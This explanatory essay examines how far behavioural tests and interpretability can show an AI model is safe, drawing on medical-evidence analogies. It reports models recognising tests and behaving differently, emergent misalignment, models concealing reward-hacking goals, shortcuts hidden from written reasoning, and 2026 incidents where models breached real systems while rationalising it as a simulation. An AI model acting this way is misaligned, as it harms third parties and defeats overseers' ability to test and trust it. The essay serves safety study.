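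The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of everything people will ask. Developers usually pick hard cases instead, so a model may fail more often in tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, warns against treating its error rates on difficult prompts as typical of average use.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model never fails in the 99% of uses that resemble its tests, but fails one time in ten in the other 1%. It will fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, and more tests of the same kind will not reveal these failures.

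Doctors also have to extrapolate when they treat patients unlike those in a trial. But a drug has a short list of approved uses, and doctors know many of the ways patients differ. Nobody can list all the conditions in which people will use a general-purpose model, and testers often don't know which differences will affect its behaviour.

Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much results can depend on the test conditions. In one, OpenAI gave models extremely hard security puzzles and planted an improper shortcut. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a serious attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. In the other, models met warnings or access restrictions during office work. Sol tried to get round them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both tests measure whether a model respects limits, but someone who saw only the first might have concluded that Astra always does. OpenAI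 cautions that Astra's zero in the first test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, because the text it receives can contain signs of a test, such as an oddly neat scenario or a question that resembles an exam. If it does, the results may describe only how it behaves in tests. Drug trials often conceal who is receiving the drug because patients and doctors who know may behave differently, but the drug itself acts the same way in a trial as outside one.

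In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how well models recognise tests. They showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study covered nine models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUC, a measure of how well a model told the two apart, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out a task as an agent.

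Li and colleagues then measured how well 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a real problem to solve, and the researchers averaged its answers. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested had the highest AUC of that company's models.

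These scores may partly reflect a shortcut, like those of the X-ray models that could tell which hospital an image came from. The real conversations involved various AI models, and every judge tended to rate conversations with Claude's replies as more like real use. In a separate experiment, which model wrote the replies explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations. Li and colleagues developed a partial correction for this, but the AUCs above don't include it.

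A model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without behaving differently. Developers therefore also check whether models mention being tested in the reasoning they write before answering. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that the rate was significantly higher than in earlier models, but that recognising tests had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

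Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra, said that because the model recognised tests more often, its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes the passage.

If a model can recognise tests, good results could be very weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Suppose one model always behaves well, and another misbehaves in a tenth of situations unless it recognises that it is being tested. If the second model recognised no tests, its chance of passing 100 would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a clean record would practically rule it out. If it recognised 95% of tests, it would fail only 0.5% of all tests, and its chance of passing 100 would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%. Someone who started with even odds between the two models would then be only 62% confident, after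 100 passes, of having the good one.

More tests would help in this example, since the bad model would have less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000 of them. But if it recognised every test, adding more would not help. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how much the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and researchers know much less about that than about how often it recognises one.

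### Emergent misalignment

Two models can also do equally well in tests that miss the situations in which they differ. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not mentioning the flaws. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although the new examples were all about code. A developer who retested only the model's programming would have missed this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

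Some of the same researchers later found that the effect can be present even when the usual tests don't detect it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer like computer code, which resembled the training examples.

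| Share of misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code in training | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| With the code layout, 20% insecure code in training | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| With the code layout, 90% insecure code in training | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. By the 3/n rule, 800 clean answers put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in a remark about being bored, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The limit was sound for the original eight questions, but it did not cover a question that differed by one word.

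The researchers knew to ask about fishing because they had chosen the training examples. A tester who knew nothing about the training would have had little reason to ask. So knowing how developers made a model can help testers decide where to test it, even if nobody understands how the model works. Similarly, doctors can identify which patients to worry about because they know how the liver breaks down paracetamol.

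Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much a single score can leave out. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 altered models. They gave each model the eight standard questions and separately measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For each behaviour, they calculated how much worse the model had become as a fraction of how much worse it could have become. For example, a model that deceived in 40% of cases before fine-tuning and 52% afterwards had moved 12 of a possible 60 percentage points, a change of 0.20.

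The standard score correlated well with the overall size of the change (0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of altered models with identical standard scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Someone choosing between two such models on their scores alone could unknowingly choose the more deceptive one. However, other AI models judged the answers, and the researchers fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may not recur.

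Emergent misalignment also doesn't affect every model equally. The two newest models in the study changed very little, by an average of 0.08 and 0.001, though the fine-tuning method may have had less effect on the second because of its design.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more fragile than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. This is a reason to doubt that narrow training gives a model a stable bad character. But if details as minor as the length of training examples can change a model's behaviour, testers will find it hard to know what to check.

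### The 2026 incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a piece of secret text. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and over seven runs they acted against real systems.

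In July Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. It now thinks it relied too heavily on those statements. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, investigators changed the evidence in front of the model at points in the record and restarted it from there. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying its actions and that the model was reckless in pursuing its task.

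The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had written that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. In the reruns, it acted against the company's system at these rates:

- with the original evidence: 69%
- with added evidence that the company was real: 67%
- with a notice on the system that access was not permitted: 23%
- with an instruction that prohibited access: 0%

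These are black-box experiments in Peto's sense. The investigators changed one input, left the rest alone and recorded what the model did. Although nobody knew how the model arrived at its actions, the results are good evidence that clear statements about permission affected its behaviour and that evidence that the situation was real did not, at least in this case.

Anthropic had not found misalignment this severe in its tests before release. None of its cybersecurity tests had included both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and a task with no permitted solution. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. The version without this practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much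 more usable. Anthropic released that version and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation and measured how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for the older Opus 4.8. The rates for two newer models were 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A behavioural test could therefore expose the problem once someone knew which conditions to include.

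The 82% doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would cause harm in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise. In every harmful run, the model had also indicated in its reasoning that the situation was fake in some way, this time correctly. So recognising a test can make behaviour worse as well as better. A model that acts recklessly whenever it classifies a situation as fake is dangerous if it sometimes misclassifies real ones, as happened in the incidents.

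Anthropic also searched about 481 million records from its tests, training and other internal work, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The search was automated and may have missed cases, as an earlier, smaller search missed the fourth incident. Even if it missed nothing, a model that rarely fails on average could still fail often in rare conditions. This low average is some reason to trust a model to draft letters, but very little reason to give it a long and perhaps impossible task with access to real systems.

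The incidents also made Anthropic less certain about its newer models, so in its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low.

### Trusting a track record

People are opaque too. A hospital can't see how a surgeon's brain makes decisions, so it relies on her exams, references and the results of her past operations. People also know when someone is testing them. Learner drivers are presumably more careful with an examiner in the car, but a driving test is still useful. If records and tests are good enough for people, it may seem inconsistent to demand more from a model.

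This is a good argument for taking a model's record seriously, but employers can use what they already know about people to interpret a person's record. They have seen how earlier surgeons with similar training turned out, and they don't expect a bad cookery course to affect how a surgeon treats patients. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that nobody can yet make such assumptions about models. Many copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once, whereas a surgeon's mistakes affect only her own patients. A model's record soon goes out of date, too. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and was testing its successor by September.

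Large-scale use can still provide evidence that no practical set of tests could match. If ten million real conversations pass without a particular kind of harm, its rate in those conditions is probably below 3 in 10 million. But this works only if someone notices the harm when it happens. If reviewers catch one case in ten, the limit rises to 3 in a million. People will probably notice if a model deletes their files, but may never find out that it gave them subtly bad advice. People also get this evidence only after taking the risk, which is hard to justify when a single failure could be disastrous.

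### More realistic tests

Developers can get some of the same evidence before release by building tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a message from the user and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in that way after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and compared the forecasts with the rates seen after release.

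When the rate of a kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The models identified replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as they identified real conversations as tests. By contrast, Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests more than 99% of the time.

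The forecasts were less useful when little had changed. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that it would behave like the previous model. For one of the 20, a form of cheating called calculator hacking, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in every 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which engineers may be able to reduce.

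The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least about 30 of every million replies. A rarer failure could still matter a great deal if it were severe.

OpenAI has since used the method on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's replies received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

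Replaying old conversations can't test a model in conditions that have never come up. When a new model can do things earlier ones couldn't, people will give it tasks nobody would have tried before, and the old records will contain few examples of them. Developers then have to imagine the new conditions and build tests for them, which Anthropic failed to do before its models reached the internet.

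## What does looking inside a model add to testing it?

Someone who knew why a model behaves as it does might be able to predict its behavior in conditions that have never come up, just as a pharmacologist who knows how the kidneys clear a drug can estimate the drug's concentration in patients the trial left out. This is one of the main hopes behind interpretability, which is research into how a trained model computes its outputs. Its findings are claims about mechanisms, so they raise the same problems as claims about mechanisms in the body.

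### Features, connections and interventions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its layers consist of simple units called neurons. A single neuron is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for more meaningful units inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They trained a substitute model to reproduce much of Claude's internal activity using 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that often goes with something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers labelled features by reading passages that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated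 how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of others and drew a diagram of the most important connections.

Such a diagram fits Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, with features as the entities and raising and lowering as the activities. But it describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in Claude itself and checking what happens to the output.

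For example, Claude correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram suggested that Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate step about the state. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only one.

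In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) argues that all explanations of a model's output are causal claims in James Woodward's sense. An explanation must describe the model accurately, imply the actual output for the actual input, and be correct about how some change would have altered that output. Swapping Texas for California meets the last condition directly.

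The swap is also a black-box experiment, but on part of the model instead of the whole. The researchers changed one thing inside Claude and recorded the result, without following every calculation that turned the California features into the word "Sacramento". Their method also doesn't explain why the model draws on one earlier word and not another, because it copies that pattern from the original model. If we had to know the mechanism beneath a causal claim before accepting it, this experiment would not count as evidence either.

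Broadbent's argument is about endless demands for mechanisms, but in a neural network, unlike a body, the demands can stop at additions, multiplications and other simple operations that engineers chose. A complete list of these operations would be accurate, but it would not help anyone predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Interpretability researchers want a description that is both accurate and short enough to use.

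### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not add two-digit numbers as children learn to at school. When it receives 36 + 59, it works along two routes at once:

1. One route makes a rough estimate. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other route finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which says that the sum ends in 5.
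3. The two results combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They examined its internal activity on this longer prompt and found the same two routes as before, with no sign of carrying. Claude had described a possible mechanism instead of the actual one.

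Claude can misdescribe how it adds without being deceptive. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add by having its parameters adjusted until its answers improved. Nothing in this training guarantees that its explanation will match its method.

The researchers also tested the addition-table feature by intervening on a very different kind of text. The feature was active when Claude predicted the year of an academic citation from the volume number, 36, of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected.

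A test of Claude's arithmetic would count 95 as correct whichever method produced it, but knowing the method could help a tester choose which sums to try. Someone who believed Claude's account that it carries digits would expect Claude to be wrong by exactly 10 mainly when it forgot to carry. If Claude actually combines an estimate of the total with a last digit, a poor estimate could produce the same error in 32 + 54, where there is nothing to carry.

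### Looking inside a medical answer

Lindsey and colleagues also told Claude about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs. They asked which other symptom to check for, and Claude suggested disturbed vision. The prompt never named pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about poor appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

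This is better than a heat map that highlights the words "blood pressure", because it shows what Claude inferred from them and that the inference affected its answer. A doctor could compare that inference with her own reasoning. But none of this shows that the woman has pre-eclampsia or that asking about her vision will help her. Watson warns that people often don't say whether an explanation is supposed to be true of the model or of the world.

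The method worked less well in the case of a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Claude suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good way to distinguish two possible heart conditions. The researchers could not tell from the diagram whether Claude had chosen the question for that reason.

### How much current methods cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what was happening in the model. The published cases are successes, and the researchers call them a biased sample. They found signs of planning in about half of the poems they studied, but couldn't tell whether Claude hadn't planned the others or the method had missed the planning.

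Some of the checks are also weaker than they look, because the way the researchers suppress a feature guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in Claude's output, which the method can't guarantee.

Watson makes a related complaint that popular methods for explaining single predictions, such as LIME, hardly ever come with an error rate. Doctors would not accept a blood test if nobody knew how often it was wrong. One success shows that a method can find a real mechanism, but not how often it misses real mechanisms or reports false ones.

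How often an inspection misses a problem matters most when someone wants reassurance. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that an inspection would reveal such a goal a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. Finding nothing would then lower the probability only to about 43%. That is weak evidence, like a failed search for a mechanism in medicine. Nobody knows how often inspections find such goals. Insight into a quarter of prompts doesn't measure this, because one revealing prompt might be enough to expose a goal, or a goal might be active only on prompts nobody tried.

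### Several mechanisms for one network

An interpretability finding can pass every test while other explanations pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs was on.

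They tried two common strategies. The first was to find a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and then interpret it. Many parts did so perfectly, and each allowed several interpretations. The second was to start with a possible algorithm and look for places in the network that respond to interventions as the algorithm's steps should. They tested only two algorithms for exclusive or, and the same network matched each one perfectly in several places.

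An invented network shows how this can happen. Its inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1. The first layer has three neurons: p is 1 when only a is 1, q is 1 when only b is 1, and s is 1 when both are. Each is otherwise 0. The second layer has two neurons, u = p + q + s and v = s. The network answers yes if u − v is more than one half.

| a, b | p | q | s | u | v | u − v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
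| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

A researcher who studies the first layer might say that the network checks whether only a is on and whether only b is on, and outputs yes if either is true. Switching p or q on or off always has the effect this predicts. Another researcher, who studies the second layer, might say that the network checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs yes if the first is true and the second false. Switching u or v on or off also always has the effect this predicts.

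Both accounts in this example are true, because they describe different stages of one calculation, but neither describes the network's whole algorithm. If someone removed v, the network would start answering yes when both inputs were on, and a researcher who had studied only p and q would have no reason to expect that. Méloux and colleagues count such accounts as incompatible because each assigns the network different internal steps. That seems too strong for cases like this one, but their results do show that passing the usual tests doesn't make an explanation unique or complete.

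Their networks were tiny, so the number of rival explanations may be different in a language model. But researchers can't list every possible explanation for a model with billions of parameters, so they may be less likely to notice a rival.

Páez goes further in *Axe the X in XAI*, arguing that nobody can truthfully explain a model's output, because many different sets of parameters can make equally good predictions and nobody can verify which set produced it. This doesn't follow for a model whose developers have the parameters. The training data may not determine the parameters in advance, but after training the developers can read them and repeat the calculation exactly. It remains uncertain which simpler description of that calculation is right.

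Páez more usefully proposes judging whether people understand a model by how successfully they can use it. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that people could accept any explanation that lets them predict or control the model, even if it isn't the only one that does. By this standard, trust in an account of a model's internal workings should depend on whether the account correctly predicts what the model does in conditions that weren't used to produce it.

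### The search for a hidden goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could discover a goal that a model had learned to conceal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. Marks and colleagues gave a model documents describing a fictional study of the mistakes that reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and not to mention them. The model also began to exploit mistakes it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

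Four teams who didn't know about the model's hidden goal had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams received its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams used a mixture of interpretability, revealing prompts and searches of the training data.

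This result is weak evidence for interpretability, though it is often taken as a success for it. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the data, and the data contained descriptions of the mistakes the model was exploiting, so searching for odd documents might have been enough. Also, only one team had restricted access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance it would be that team. A better experiment would assign many teams at random to receive the parameters, the data, both or neither.

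Anthropic has since had AI agents try the same investigation with interpretability tools but without the training data. The agents identified the goal in about 13% of individual attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many attempts, the rate rose to 42%. This suggests the goal can be found without the data, but not reliably.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the inside of the same model, knowing what its goal was. They found a feature for the reward models' mistakes that was active on all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant. When they presented the same text without that layout, it was active on only one. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

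- The model had been likely to follow a poem with an unrequested verse about having written it. The probability fell from about 48% to 12%.
- After a list of law schools, 42% of its replies had told the reader to call the emergency services about any crime, and 56% had encouraged voting. These fell to 6% and 0%.

Prompts alone could have revealed each of these habits. The interventions add evidence that the habits had a common cause, since suppressing one group of features reduced them all. This could help a developer predict other behaviours.

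They also found a difference that was not visible in the model's behaviour. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The features for pleasing reward models contributed only weakly to this answer, which came mostly from a direct habit of mentioning chocolate in connection with recipes. Retraining that removed the general aim of pleasing reward models might therefore leave some of the habit, while fixing only the recipe answers would leave the aim in place.

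### Evidence that a model recognises a test

Looking inside a model might also help researchers measure how much its behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Behavioural studies can't easily measure this by comparing a test with a more realistic one, because the two usually differ in other ways too. If researchers can find and suppress the features that represent "this is a test", they can compare the model's behaviour with and without them on the same test.

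Anthropic tried this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with artificial or suspicious scenarios. When they suppressed these patterns during safety tests, misaligned behaviour rose moderately in some cases. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour.

This was evidence about a question that more tests of the same kind could not have answered. But the suppressed patterns may have other functions. If they also help a model detect that an email is fraudulent, suppressing them could make it behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. And if the researchers find only some of the relevant patterns, the model may still detect the test, which would lead them to underestimate the effect. Suppressing unrelated patterns for comparison helps with the first problem but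 not the second.

### Written reasoning as a claimed mechanism

Developers also read the reasoning that models write before answering, to find out why a model did something. This takes much less work than studying features. There is more reason to think this reasoning is part of the mechanism than an explanation given afterwards, because the text a model has already written is part of its input when it produces the next word. The reasoning may still omit or misrepresent what determined the answer.

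Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku doing this. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which would make the product 4, but the cosine is about 0.755. Looking inside the model, the researchers found that Claude had divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, though its written steps presented this as a calculation of the cosine. When they suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. On an easier problem involving the square root of 64, Claude always calculated the root correctly and ignored the wrong suggestion.

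Varying the suggestion would have shown that Claude relied on it, even without a look inside the model. The internal evidence also showed how the suggestion entered the calculation. Neither kind of evidence explains why Claude relied on the suggestion.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

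Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at first, and the 26% increase means that it later took 126. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

Google also had a similar run in which scoring no longer included the model's written thoughts, and there its mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, and it didn't require knowing which parameters had changed or how. Two small runs aren't enough to tell how large the effect would be in other models, but OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that penalising a model's stated intention to cheat could teach it to cheat without stating the intention. Dragan and Popa (2026),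 in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

A model may also be able to shape its reasoning when it has a motive to. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a test of how well models can control their written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Having this ability doesn't show that a model uses it to hide anything, but a developer who relies on written reasoning for reassurance needs to know about it.

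Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because even at the end of Google's run it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts. Finding a shortcut in the reasoning is also stronger evidence than finding none, although Anthropic found after the 2026 incidents that even a plausible written explanation can mislead.

### How much can interpretability deliver?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that interpretability was urgent because very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone understood how it worked. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could check a model for tendencies to deceive or seek power, and for other faults. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. Amodei also wanted other companies to invest more in the research and governments to encourage it.

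The argument gives a good reason to do the research, but an urgent need for a reliable scan is not evidence that one is possible. The experiments with hidden goals are encouraging partly because researchers planted the goals and knew what the correct answer would be. If a goal arises by accident, there may be no convenient feature or documents that reveal it.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied the following month that interpretability would not reliably reveal a deceptive AI. Current methods leave much of a model's activity unexplained, and failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He didn't think behavioural tests would be reliable either, since a capable model might recognise them as tests. He therefore recommended using interpretability as one safeguard among several. In December 2025 his team said it was shifting from trying to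 reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where it could measure whether partial understanding was useful.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more sceptical. In a 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he argued that years of work on the detailed mechanisms of neural networks had produced little of practical value, and that systems this complex may not have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. He prefers to find broad patterns of internal activity that accompany something like honesty and learn to adjust them, without tracing every connection.

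Google DeepMind's own results gave this view some support. In March 2025 its researchers reported that a popular way of finding features did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests. A probe is a small statistical model that learns which activity inside a network goes with a label such as "harmful". Building one doesn't require knowing how that activity arises or what it does next, so probes have the same weakness as black-box epidemiology. If the harmful requests in a probe's training data were longer than the harmless ones, it might learn to detect length instead of harm.

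Hendrycks's objection is strongest against the hope of a complete explanation and less convincing against partial explanations, because people can learn something useful about a model without understanding all of it. The chocolate example suggests that tracing connections can also reveal things that don't show up in a broad pattern, though one artificial case doesn't show how often this will happen.

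Evidential Pluralism, which Williamson (2021) applied to this subject in *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI*, is helpful here mainly for its advice to examine studies of mechanism as well as studies of association. For example, a claim that a hidden goal causes a model's behaviour is better supported if the behaviour varies across prompts as we would expect if the model had that goal, and if suppressing the features for the goal also reduces the behaviour. The requirement to establish that some mechanism exists adds little, because a model is a computer program, so there must be a mechanism if changing a prompt changes the output.

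How much safety internal inspection adds to behavioural testing depends on whether the two methods miss the same dangerous models. Suppose tests miss 20% of dangerous models and inspection misses 50%. Using both would miss only 10% if the failures are independent, but still 20% if inspection also misses every dangerous model that passes the tests. Inspection is most promising for a model that behaves well only because it recognises tests, since inspection might detect that recognition.
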